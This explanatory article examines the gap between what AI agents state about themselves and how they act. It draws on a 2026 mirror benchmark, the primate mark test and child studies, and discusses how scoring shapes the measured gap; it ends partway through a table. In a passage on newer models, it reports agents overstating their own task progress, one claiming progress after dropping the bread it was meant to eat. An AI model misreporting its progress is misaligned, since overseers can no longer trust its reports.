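# The gap between self-attribution and action in AI agents

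## What self-attribution is and how it can come apart from action

A self-attribution is a statement or other output in which an AI agent assigns a property, role or limit to itself, such as that its body is green, that it is the reviewer, or that it cannot finish the task. An agent can make a correct self-attribution and still act as if it were false. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots in a room with a mirror and coloured cubes, where each robot had to work out its body colour and select the matching cube. When the prompt misstated the robot's colour, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named the true colour at some point in 95% of episodes but chose the right cube in only 33%, about the same as guessing among three cubes.

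An agent here is a model that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result, until it stops or runs out of steps. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its harness. The mirror experiment used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, in this case including action commands. At each step the model received a first-person image, a short history and its position. It returned a description of the view, its reasoning, a move, a summary to carry forward and an entry for its own identity. The same model therefore produces both the statement and the action, often in one reply.

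The attribution-action gap is the difference between how often an agent states the right fact about itself and how often it acts correctly on that fact. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62. At least 62% of the episodes must therefore have contained a correct statement and still ended in failure, because the successes can account for at most 33 of the 95 percentage points. A small gap does not rule out frequent mismatches. If an agent names its colour correctly only in one half of its episodes and picks the right cube only in the other half, its gap is zero even though it never does both in the same episode.

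A knowing-doing gap is the same kind of difference between belief and action, except that the belief is about the task or the world instead of the agent itself. If an agent fails to act on correct beliefs about doors and cubes as often as it fails to act on a correct belief about its own colour, the gap between self-attribution and action needs no separate explanation.

### Four meanings of "knows what it is"

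Saying that a robot knows it is green can mean that its model contains this information somewhere. A neural network computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the robot's colour from them. A successful probe shows that the colour can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

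Self-attribution can also mean that the robot gives the right answer about itself. Such answers are easy to collect, but an agent can answer correctly by luck or by repeating its prompt. Several of the models that Ziliotto and colleagues tested named a colour as their own even in a room with no mirror.

A stricter meaning is that some action depends on the fact. One correct choice of cube does not establish this, since a guess succeeds a third of the time. The proper test is to change only the robot's body colour and see whether its choice changes too.

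A stable policy, a way of choosing actions that keeps using the fact over many steps, is the most demanding. The green robot has to turn away from the mirror, cross the room, come within one step of the green cube, select it and declare the task complete. If someone stopped it halfway and asked, it might pick green but still end up at the wrong cube or wander until it ran out of steps.

A measured attribution-action gap sets the stated answer against an action, or against a whole policy. It gives no direct evidence about the activations.

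### Monitoring and control

Psychologists made a related distinction decades ago, between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. John Flavell's 1979 work opened the study of metacognition, a person's knowledge and regulation of their own thinking. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as having two levels. The lower level does a task, such as memorising a list of words, while the higher level keeps a model of how the task is going. In monitoring, information flows up to the higher level, as when a student judges that they haven't learned half the list. In control, the higher level directs the lower one, as when the student uses that judgement to decide whether to keep studying. A student may judge accurately and still stop too early, so the accuracy of the judgement can't be used to measure how well the student studies.

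In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to agents whose tasks may be impossible. They score whether the agent judges feasibility well ("know"), whether it takes the action that the evidence warrants ("act"), and whether, when challenged, it keeps a sound judgement but revises an unsound one ("hold"). The warranted action depends only on the task, so the agent should proceed if the task is feasible and defer if it is not. They include both feasible and impossible tasks because an agent that refused everything would otherwise appear to have excellent control.

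The borrowed terms "monitoring" and "control" are useful for describing AI agents as long as they refer to measurements. A researcher can score both without assuming that the model contains a higher level that watches a lower one.

### The mark test and its criterion

The best-known test of self-recognition does not rely on statements. Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, reported that chimpanzees with long experience of mirrors could recognise their own reflections and that monkeys apparently could not. *Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) describes the procedure, in which each chimpanzee spent ten days alone with a full-length mirror. At first the animals threatened the reflection and bobbed and called at it, as they would with a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their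 teeth.

Gallup took this as recognition but expected sceptics to dismiss it as a subjective impression, so he anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had checked on his own skin that the dye had no smell or feel, and the chimpanzees could not see either spot without a mirror. After they recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks without the mirror. When he brought it back, touches rose more than 25-fold, and some animals looked at or sniffed the fingers they had used. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror made no such touches and treated the reflection as another animal.

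The criterion is an action partly because researchers can't ask a chimpanzee whether it recognizes itself. Such an action is also more informative than attention. Some researchers have counted longer looking at the mirror as a sign of self-recognition in tamarins, but Gallup, Anderson and Shillito object in *The Mirror Test* that a monkey which takes its reflection for another monkey would also stare if that monkey suddenly had bright purple hair. Reaching for its own brow is harder to explain that way, because the animal has to connect what it sees in the mirror to its own body. The comparison with the no-mirror period shows that the reach depends on the reflection. In the terms above, the mark test measures an action that depends on a fact about the self.

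Failing the mirror test is less informative than passing it, because a subject may recognise itself and not care about the mark. *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II* (Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere, 1996) found that the classic version, with rouge on the face, produces false negatives in 18-month-old children, some of whom recognise themselves but leave the mark alone. In monkeys, there is a control for such indifference, since individuals that ignored marks on the face did respond to marks on the wrist or belly, which they could see directly.

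Researchers have disputed what a pass shows ever since. Gallup and colleagues hold that it indicates self-awareness, which at its simplest is the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They argue that an animal without some prior sense of self could not work out whose image it was seeing. Cecilia Heyes proposed that the chimpanzees were still groggy from the anaesthetic during the period without the mirror and touched their faces more as it wore off. Later tests count against her explanation. The touches came soon after the mirror appeared and then became less frequent, and chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. Chimpanzees also passed in studies that used no anaesthetic. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies, but Gallup and colleagues reply that training the response that counts as a pass is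 like teaching someone the answers to an IQ test.

These replies give strong evidence that the touch depends on the mirror, but much weaker evidence that the animal has a self-concept. An animal might pass by learning that the movements it sees match the movements it feels. Ziliotto and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Liangtang Chang and colleagues, in which monkeys showed mirror self-recognition after training on that kind of association. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf thinks the test marks a real step in development, but he calls it debatable whether passing shows more than knowledge of one's outward appearance. Ziliotto and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining their target as a functional capability, the use of reflected evidence to guide action, which doesn't require a self-concept.

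### Children who name themselves and do not reach

Most children pass the mark test between 18 and 24 months. *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback* (Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux, 1996) added a delay between the event and the image. Experimenters filmed 42 children aged two to four at play, secretly placed a large sticker on each child's head during filming, and showed them the tape about three minutes later. None of the two-year-olds reached up for the sticker, compared with 25% of the three-year-olds and 75% of the four-year-olds.

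A second experiment, which used Polaroid photographs instead of video with 60 three- and four-year-olds, showed a gap between what the children said and what they did. The experimenter pointed to the picture, asked who it was and what was on the head, and then asked where the sticker really was. Of the three-year-olds, 37% reached for it, compared with 87% of the four-year-olds. Yet almost all the children who failed to reach had labelled the image correctly, and they removed the sticker once they had a mirror. In a third experiment, with 48 children aged between two and a half and three and a half, 67% passed with live video and 37% with delayed video.

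Povinelli proposed that a young child has a self confined to the present, and starts to join past and present states into one continuing person only at about four. On this view, a younger child can say "that's me" about a photograph without concluding "so the sticker is on my head now".

Suddendorf tested this reading in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*. He gave 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds the sticker task on delayed video, and also a version in which the tape showed someone slipping a teddy bear into a box in the room. If the difficulty lay in children's idea of themselves, the bear should have been easier to find than the sticker, but it was not.

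| Task on delayed video | Three-year-olds who passed | Four-year-olds who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the child's own head | 55% | 75% |
| Teddy bear in the room | 50% | 80% |

Performance on the two tasks was correlated, and 36 of the 40 children had labelled their own image correctly. All but one of the children who missed the sticker on video found it with a mirror. Suddendorf concludes that young children have a general difficulty in using surprising information from a recording to reason about the room they are in. The apparent attribution-action gap may therefore be a knowing-doing gap that happened to involve the self. *Young children's understanding of photo self-representations* provides similar evidence. Three-year-olds reliably reached for a sticker they saw in a photograph only after someone had shown them how a recent photograph can help them find a hidden object.

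### Children who state a rule and sort by another

In a card game that Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanya Rapus used in a 1996 study, the fact in question is a rule, not a fact about the self. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) describes the game. The child first sorts red rabbits and blue boats by colour, matching them to two target cards, for example a blue rabbit and a red boat. The experimenter then announces that the game is now shape, so every card that went with the boat must now go with the rabbit, and vice versa.

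Three- to four-year-olds typically keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules on every trial and the children answer correctly when asked where things go in the shape game. By five, most children switch easily. Zelazo and colleagues call this an abulic dissociation, a split between having knowledge and using it. In their theory, the younger child holds both pairs of rules but lacks a higher-order rule for choosing between them ("if we are playing shape, use these; if colour, use those"), so the child follows the more practised pair. Memory load seems a poor alternative explanation, because children of this age usually coped with four rules at once when the rules did not conflict.

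*When seeing is knowing (2012)* cast doubt on the original study's claim that children know the rule they fail to use. The target cards stay in view while a child answers questions about the shape game, so the child can answer by finding the matching picture. When the cards were out of sight, children who failed at sorting could only guess. They may never have had the rule in a form they could apply, in which case there is no gap between knowledge and use to explain.

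### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation is good performance on one measure and poor performance on another that supposedly tests the same knowledge. This pattern can suggest separate systems for knowing and acting. Hauser (2003), in *Knowing about knowing*, argues in this direction from patients who have implicit knowledge in some domain but cannot use it to act, and from a similar pattern in infants.

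Correct answers paired with wrong actions are not enough to show that a child's knowledge is divided. Suppose that children's grasp of a fact varies from 0 to 1, and that answering a question about it takes a grasp of 0.3 while acting on it takes 0.6. Every child between those values will answer correctly and act wrongly because the action test is harder, even with a single store of knowledge and no barrier inside it. A difference in difficulty can always produce a gap in one direction, and the card-sorting dispute shows how an unnoticed aid, such as a picture on the table, can make the verbal test easier.

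Evidence for separate systems would be stronger if some agents could act correctly on a fact but not state it, while others could state it but not act on it. Difficulty alone does not predict both patterns. Noise can still produce a few cases of each, however. In Suddendorf's study, six children found the bear but missed the sticker and six did the opposite, but that is not enough to infer separate systems for bears and stickers.

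Better evidence comes from changing one demand at a time. Replacing the sticker with a bear kept the delayed video but removed the self, and the task was still difficult. Hiding the target cards kept the same questions but removed the visual help, and the apparent knowledge disappeared. Chen and colleagues call the distance between their agents' recognising a blocked task and handling it properly an operational gap. They do not interpret this gap as the causal effect of recognition on action, because their behavioural score also requires the agent to give the right reason and fabricate nothing. The two measures in the mirror benchmark also make unequal demands. An agent can name its colour at any step and needs to be right only once, but it selects a cube only once, after walking to it.

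## An agent that must find its own colour in a mirror

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues released their mirror benchmark in May 2026. Each agent steers a humanoid robot around a room in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robot cannot see its own colour without the mirror, so it has to look there to tell which of three cubes to select.

### One step of an episode

At every step the model receives one image from the robot's camera and text giving the task, the robot's position and heading, the previous action and reasoning, the number of steps left, and a warning if the robot has just bumped into a wall. The model gets no earlier images, so if it saw a green robot in the mirror ten steps ago, that information is available only in the notes it passes from one step to the next.

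The model then picks one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left by 30 degrees, turn right by 30 degrees, or "done". Every reply must also include an identification, either the colour the model takes itself to be or "unknown". The model must leave the selected cube as "none" until it picks "done", which ends the episode. Under the prompt's rules, the robot may select a cube only from within one step and should keep exploring if it is unsure.

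Suppose a green robot starts facing the cubes with the mirror behind it. Six turns bring the mirror into view. The model has to work out that the green figure is its reflection and record the colour, then turn back, find the green cube, walk to it and declare the task done. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, which is enough for all this and a fair amount of wandering.

The task text tells the model to identify its body colour "using mirror evidence", but the model still has to find the mirror, which has no label or frame. The experimenters left these out to make it harder for a model to rely on training text about mirrors.

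The experiment included eight models from five developers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Gemma 4 in two sizes, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Ministral 3 14B. Each model played 21 episodes in each of five conditions, for 840 episodes in all. The robot's colour and the colours and positions of the cubes changed from run to run.

### The five conditions

In the basic condition, the mirror is present and nothing interferes with it. The second condition removes the mirror but keeps the same instructions, so the model still has to identify itself, now without any evidence from a mirror. Any success must come from guessing or a shortcut, and the experimenters expected scores to collapse.

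The third condition brings the mirror back but tells the robot the wrong colour in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the task. The prompt normally begins "You are a robot control agent". Here, the first line might be "You are a red robot" when the robot is green. The rest of the prompt is the same.

In the fourth condition, one to six other robots with random colours move about the room, so the robot has to work out which figure in the mirror is itself. The experimenters hoped that a capable agent would move and watch which reflection moved with it. This is difficult because the model can compare the current image with only its own written notes.

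The fifth condition adds clutter that partly hides the reflections, and it also changes the task. The robot no longer has a cube to choose. Its prompt contains instructions to explore the room and observe the other robots, but none to find out its own colour. It must still fill in the identification entry, and it succeeds if its last identification is correct.

### What the metrics count

For one episode, let *c* be the robot's true colour, *s*(t) the colour it states at step t, and *k* the colour of the cube it selects. Let *m*(t) be 1 if mirror evidence is visible at step t and 0 otherwise, and let τ be the step at which the robot declares the task done.

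| Metric | What it records for one episode | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (TSA) | The robot selects the cube of its own colour | *k* = *c* at step τ |
| Correct attribution at least once (CAAL) | The robot states its true colour at some step before the end | *s*(t) = *c* for some t < τ |
| Mirror consultation (MCR) | Mirror evidence comes into view before the end | *m*(t) = 1 for some t < τ |
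| Mirror then action (MTATO) | The same, but only for successful episodes | *m*(t) = 1 for some t < τ, given *k* = *c* |
| Confabulation (CR) | The robot states a definite colour before any mirror evidence is visible | the first t with a definite *s*(t) comes before the first t with *m*(t) = 1, or no such *m*(t) exists |
| Time to decision (TTD) | How long the robot takes to finish | τ, or the length of the episode if it never declares "done" |

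All but the last are yes-or-no scores. The published figure for a model is the average over its 21 episodes, or over only the successful ones for mirror then action. A task success of 0.905 therefore means 19 successes out of 21. The standard error for a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/20), which is about 0.11 when p is near 0.5. Two models that differ by two or three episodes may well be equally good.

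Checking whether a robot names its own colour correctly at least once is a generous measure, because a robot that states red, blue and green in turn gets full credit if one of them is right.

The table gives both for every model and condition, with task success first and correct attribution second. The last row averages the eight models.

| Model | Mirror present | No mirror | False prompt | Other robots | Partly hidden reflection |
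|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.57 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.62 | 0.19 / 0.62 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.76 | 0.24 / 0.00 |
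| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.38 / 0.86 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.24 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 0.81 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| Average | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.04 |

### With the mirror and without it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the plain mirror, succeeding in 19 of 21 episodes and stating its true colour at least once in every episode. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded in 15. Ministral 3 14B succeeded in two, although it stated the right colour in 14. The average gap between stating and choosing is already 0.24 in this condition, where nobody lies to the robot and no other robots are in its way.

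Agents sometimes chose the right cube before any mirror evidence had come into view. Gemma 4 31B did so in five of its 12 successes, which is why its score for mirror then action is 0.58. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had three such successes, Gemini 2.5 Pro had two and Claude had one. Excluding these successes makes little difference for Claude, which chose correctly after seeing the mirror in 18 of 21 episodes and had stated its true colour in every one of them.

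Without the mirror, average success fell from 0.53 to 0.18, and every model did worse. This is good evidence that the reflection helped the models succeed in the basic condition. But Gemini 2.5 Pro only fell from nine successes to eight, so we can't tell much from its basic score about whether it can use a mirror.

Claude's success rate also stayed surprisingly high without a mirror, falling from 0.905 to 0.524. It stated a definite colour in all 21 of these episodes and named the right one at some point in 16. The episodes lasted 92 steps on average, so it had plenty of time to change its answer. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to shortcuts or guessing, since the room held no visible evidence of the robot's colour.

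A low score is not a bad result in this condition, because the robot cannot find the answer and the prompt tells it to keep exploring when unsure. A robot that obeys will run out of steps and score zero. Ministral came close to this, with no successes, an average of 96 steps and a definite colour in only five episodes. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a definite colour in 20 episodes and took only 15 steps on average to decide. GPT-5.1 took 98 steps on average before choosing, and picked the right cube four times without having stated the right colour beforehand.

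Ziliotto and colleagues call a definite claim made before any mirror evidence a confabulation. The term fits when there is no mirror, but is less certain to fit when there is one. Claude has a confabulation rate of 0.62 in the basic condition, or 13 episodes, and in at least 12 of them it saw the mirror later. But it stated a wrong colour before the mirror came into view in only three episodes, according to another published metric. In the other nine, the early claim was either correct or an empty entry, since the two metrics treat blanks differently. Nine lucky guesses out of 12 would be unusual with three cubes to choose from, so the scoring may have counted blanks as claims, or the robot may have seen its colour before the software registered the mirror as visible.

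### Told the wrong colour

The false prompt cut Claude's success rate from 0.905 to 0.143, the largest fall for any model. GPT-5.1 chose the right cube in 11 episodes both with and without the false prompt, which made it the most successful model when the prompt was false. Qwen fell from 15 successes to nine. Ministral improved from two to five, which is within noise.

Averaged over the eight models, success was 0.33 and correct attribution was 0.64. Two different failures contribute to the gap. Claude is the clearest example of one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash of the other. The table gives the number of episodes out of 21.

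| Under the false prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Had mirror evidence in view | 21 | 21 |
| Stated a wrong colour before seeing the mirror | 8 | 11 |
| Of these, later stated the true colour | 1 | 11 |
| Stated the true colour at least once | 6 | 20 |
| Selected the right cube | 3 | 7 |

In 15 of the 21 episodes, Claude never stated its true colour, although it had the mirror in view for an average of 37 steps per episode. It chose the right cube in three episodes, whereas picking at random would have succeeded in about seven. That result would be expected if Claude was usually looking for a cube of the colour given in the prompt. Task success does not record which wrong cube a robot selected, so this is an inference, though a fairly natural one. An agent that accepts a false statement about its colour and acts on it is mistaken, but its actions still match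 what it says about itself.

In all 11 episodes where Gemini 2.5 Flash began with a wrong colour, it stated the right one after seeing the mirror. It named the right colour in 20 episodes overall but selected the right cube in only seven, so in at least 13 episodes it stated its colour correctly and still failed. Ministral did the same in at least 11 episodes.

Even these cases differ. A robot may state green once and go back to stating red a few steps later. It may keep stating green but select the red cube, or it may never select a cube. The published averages count all three the same, though only in the second does the robot's action directly contradict what it states about itself.

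The design also leaves some doubt about what Claude got wrong. Developers usually assign a model its role in the first line of a system prompt, so "You are a red robot" can be read as a role to play. A model that accepts it may be deferring to its instructions without having misread the mirror. But the task in the same episode is to identify the robot's colour from mirror evidence, which gives the model an explicit reason to check. A version that attributed the false colour to an unreliable bystander would separate deference from poor vision. Ziliotto and colleagues describe the failure as epistemic, because the models look but do not reliably resolve the conflict in favour of what they see.

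The robots' early mistakes support the idea that the models were repeating the prompt. Across the eight models, the robot stated a definite colour before the mirror was visible in about 64 episodes in this condition, and that first colour was wrong in about 61 of them. Random guesses among the cubes would have been right about a third of the time. The confabulation rate therefore means something different here than in the room without a mirror, because a robot that repeats its prompt has a bad source for its claim rather than none.

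### Other robots in the room

With other robots present, Claude again stated its true colour at least once in every episode, but it succeeded in only 14 of 21 (0.667). In the other seven, it never made a correct choice. The drop is easier to understand here than under the false prompt, because a robot that sees a green figure and a blue figure in the mirror may state green at one step and blue at the next, and it gets full credit for attribution if either is right. In nine episodes, Claude stated a wrong colour before seeing the mirror and the right one later, so its answers did change within episodes.

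Gemini 2.5 Pro had its best result in this condition, with 15 successes compared with nine in the plain mirror room, which is odd because the task was harder. The robot took longer to decide in this condition, 43 steps on average instead of 24, and had the mirror in view in 20 episodes instead of 16. Perhaps the distractions kept it from finishing too early. The difference in successes is less than two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

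By contrast, Gemma 4 26B fell from 12 successes to four. The results do not show whether any models tested their reflections by moving, as the experimenters hoped they would. A robot could also succeed by noticing which figure stands where its reflection should be, or by picking the colour of the most prominent figure and happening to be right.

### A partly hidden reflection

Almost all the models scored low when clutter hid parts of the reflections. Claude reached 0.476, GPT-5.1 reached 0.238, and no other model scored above 0.19. Correct attribution before the final step fell to zero for four of the eight models, and confabulation nearly disappeared. Ziliotto and colleagues reject the hypothesis that mirror-guided self-identification is robust, concluding that it breaks down when the evidence is degraded.

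This evidence is weaker than it appears. The condition hid the reflections but also changed the instructions, and a robot asked to observe other robots has little reason to report on itself. Ziliotto and colleagues note that in most failures the robot finished without making a definite identification. The answer is also open-ended here, with ten possible colours, so a guess succeeds about a tenth of the time instead of a third. A test of occlusion alone would keep the cube task and its prompt and add only the clutter.

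Claude succeeded in ten episodes in this condition but has a correct attribution score of zero. This is possible because correct attribution counts only statements made before the final step, while success depends on the identification at the final step. Claude evidently left its colour open until the end. A robot that waits for enough evidence and then answers correctly can therefore score zero on attribution and have a negative "gap".

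### Robots that look every time and still fail

The robots that failed had usually found the mirror. Under the false prompt, Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Ministral had mirror evidence in view in every episode, but their success rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.52. In the condition with other robots, GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B also had it in view in every episode, and each succeeded in eight.

A single frame is enough to count as a consultation, but the agents often had the mirror in view for longer. Ministral had it in view for an average of 39 steps per episode under the false prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 38.

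The counts also indicate roughly where each robot failed between looking in the mirror, stating its colour and choosing a cube. With other robots present, Gemma 4 26B saw the mirror in 20 episodes, stated its true colour in 13 and chose the right cube in four, so it failed at both of the later stages. The corresponding counts for Claude under the false prompt were 21, six and three, so most of its failures came in reading or accepting the reflection. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they were 21, 20 and seven, so nearly all of its failures came after it had stated the right colour.

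By contrast, Gemma 4 31B under the false prompt may have failed because it often didn't look in the mirror, which was in view in only 12 of 21 episodes. It stated its true colour in seven episodes and chose the right cube in seven, always after seeing the mirror. Its attribution-action gap is zero even though it failed two thirds of the time, so a small gap does not indicate competence.

### How Ziliotto and colleagues read the results

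Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that mirror-guided self-identification can emerge in these agents but remains partial and fragile, and varies greatly between models. They report that agents often fail to use evidence they have access to, and often make plausible or even correct statements about themselves that are not reliably grounded in what they saw. They accept an episode as strong evidence of grounded self-identification only if the robot saw the mirror before acting, stated its colour correctly and succeeded at the task.

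This is a sensible standard, but its requirement about order is redundant because the consultation metric already measures whether the robot sees the mirror before finishing. The correct statement may also come at any step, so meeting all four requirements does not establish that the robot chose the cube *because of* what it had stated. Changing only the robot's colour would be a more direct test. Removing the mirror supports a causal role for the reflection on average, but it does not show that the reflection led to the statement and the statement led to the choice.

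They also report that the ability appears mainly in stronger models. Claude's and Ministral's results with the plain mirror fit this, but the middle of the ranking is less orderly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in the basic condition, and both sizes of the open-weight model Gemma scored slightly above GPT-5.1. With 21 episodes each, the samples are too small to say much about such differences.

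Ziliotto and colleagues claim only a functional ability, and they caution that the models may still rely partly on general knowledge of mirrors from their training, even though the surface is unlabelled. They suggest moving to video, to tasks in which several agents cooperate, and to models that predict the consequences of their own actions. Video would help because the models currently see one frame at a time and cannot directly watch their reflection move.

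### What newer models might do

All eight models date from 2025 or early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced the leading ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026), Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on benchmarks across the board. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4 Argon. There appears to be no published rerun of the mirror benchmark on any of these newer models, so its scores should not be taken to describe current agents. Tests of the separate skills involved give some idea of what to expect.

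The newer models probably handle reflections better. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors around robot arms that had to manipulate ordinary objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65% of episodes without a mirror, 62.5% with one mirror, 52.5% with two and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The success rates of four specialised robot policies fell far more, by between 41 and 57 percentage points on average. Astra often bumped into the upright mirrors, so part of its drop may have come from the obstacle rather than the reflection. The task never required a robot to recognise itself, and an agent could do well by ignoring the reflections.

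Models have also become better at steering a body, though from a low base. On a composite score for robot control, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 at 0.115 and the later Claude Mythos Preview at 0.389. But *HumanCLAW* (2026), a benchmark in which models act through a simulated human body, found that the best of nine models completed only 16.8% of full tasks, and that navigation alone succeeded at most 42.4% of the time. Failures included misjudging where the body was and when it had arrived. In the mirror task, a robot must judge that it is within one step of a cube before it may select it, so a robot that correctly identifies itself as green could still fail by misjudging the distance.

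*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares how well ten recent models answer questions about scenes with how well they carry out tasks. GPT-6 Astra answered 69.4% of spatial questions correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered 68.9%. On planning tasks, which required them to choose operations and follow them through, Astra completed 80.3% and Qwen-Max 36.9%. The questions and planning tasks differed in many ways, so these results don't cleanly measure the gap between knowing and doing. Still, anyone who had seen only the answers would have expected the two models to perform about equally on the tasks. Some agents also stopped before reaching the required physical state, for example by issuing a command to sit without ending up seated.

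The newer models also make mistakes in the statements themselves. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues had eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, report on their own progress during household tasks. The experimenters sometimes made an action fail or undid something the agent had achieved. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points. One agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, noticed that its hand was empty and reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress. The bread lay in plain view on the floor, and the agent's hunger level had not changed.

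## How much of the mirror gap is an effect of the scoring

In the mirror benchmark, a robot's statements about its colour need to be right only once, while success requires the robot to end the episode itself with the right cube selected. Some gap would therefore appear even if every robot's choice matched its latest statement about its colour. Rerunning the benchmark on newer models would not fix this problem.

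The published tables do not show how much of the gap arises this way, because Ziliotto and colleagues report rates for each model, not what happened in each episode. But the rates are detailed enough to recover the number of episodes behind them. These counts, and the bounds and probabilities derived from them below, do not appear in the paper.

### Right once or right at the end

Suppose a robot has no information about its colour. It sees three cubes, names the colour of one as its own, later switches to the colour of another, and finally picks a cube at random. If its true colour is equally likely to be any of the three, one of the two stated colours is correct with probability 2/3, while the random pick is correct with probability 1/3. Guessing alone therefore produces an expected attribution-action gap of 0.33. The measured gap, averaged over the eight models, was 0.24 with the plain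 mirror, 0.30 under the false prompt and 0.32 with other robots in the room.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this pattern in the room without a mirror. It scored 0.76 on attribution (16 of 21 episodes), when two guesses per episode would be expected to give 14. Its success rate was 0.52, so its gap was 0.24, the same as the eight-model average with the mirror present. This gap can't mean that the model knew the robot's colour but failed to act on it, since the room held no evidence of that colour.

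Guessing explains much less for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a mirror, it stated a definite colour in 19 episodes but was right at some point in only three. It was right in 16 episodes with the plain mirror and in 20 under the false prompt. If Flash had just run through the colours of the cubes, it would have scored well without the mirror too, so its correct statements probably depended on the reflection. Across all eight models, the average gap without a mirror was only 0.04.

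But even when a correct statement comes from the mirror, the measure ignores whatever the robot stated afterwards. Robot navigation researchers faced the same problem. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended that an agent signal that it has finished with a special "DONE" action, and that evaluators judge its position then, "not at some favorable preceding time", because an agent should understand that it has reached the goal and not merely stumble upon it. Navigation researchers still report the more lenient measure, called oracle success, which counts an episode if the agent comes within range of the goal at any time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large difference between oracle success and ordinary success indicates difficulty in learning when to stop.

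The choice of measure matters a lot even for a recent model. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026), GPT-6 Astra followed written route instructions through simulated buildings in 50 episodes. It entered the goal area in 31 episodes (62%) and was there at the end in 26 (52%), but it ended there with a stop that the control program accepted in only 18 (36%). In one of the other 32 episodes, it ran out of steps 0.68 metres from the goal while still issuing commands to move forward.

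The rate of correct attribution at least once in an episode is comparable to the 62%, and task success in the mirror room to the 36%. The 26-percentage-point difference is about as large as the average mirror gap, though it involves no fact about the self. The comparison is loose, because walking into an area and stating a colour are different achievements, but it suggests that a gap of this size is not unusual when one measure covers the whole episode and the other covers only its end.

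Reasoning models can also lose a correct answer without taking any physical action. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a reasoning trace that reaches the right answer at some point but ends on a wrong one. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), this happened in 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%) from a small model. That count depended on how often the experimenters elicited an answer during a trace. The mirror harness elicits one at every step, up to 100 times, so a long episode gives a robot many chances to be right at least once. The low rate suggests that drift need not be common, though a robot's view changes with every turn, unlike a written problem.

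### Episodes that the robot never ended

A robot that never declares "done" scores zero on task success, the same as one that picks the wrong cube. Ziliotto and colleagues therefore also report completion-conditioned success, the success rate among episodes that the agent itself ended. Comparing the two rates separates wrong choices from unfinished episodes. Under the false prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in seven of 21 episodes (0.33), and its completion-conditioned rate was 0.47. It must therefore have ended 15 episodes, choosing the wrong cube in eight of them, and left the other six unfinished.

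The table shows the same calculation for every model under the false prompt. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible number of episodes in which the robot stated its true colour and then selected the wrong cube. The lower figure is correct if as many correct statements as possible were made in successful or unfinished episodes.

| Model | Right cube | Wrong cube | Unfinished | True colour stated at least once | True colour stated, then wrong cube |
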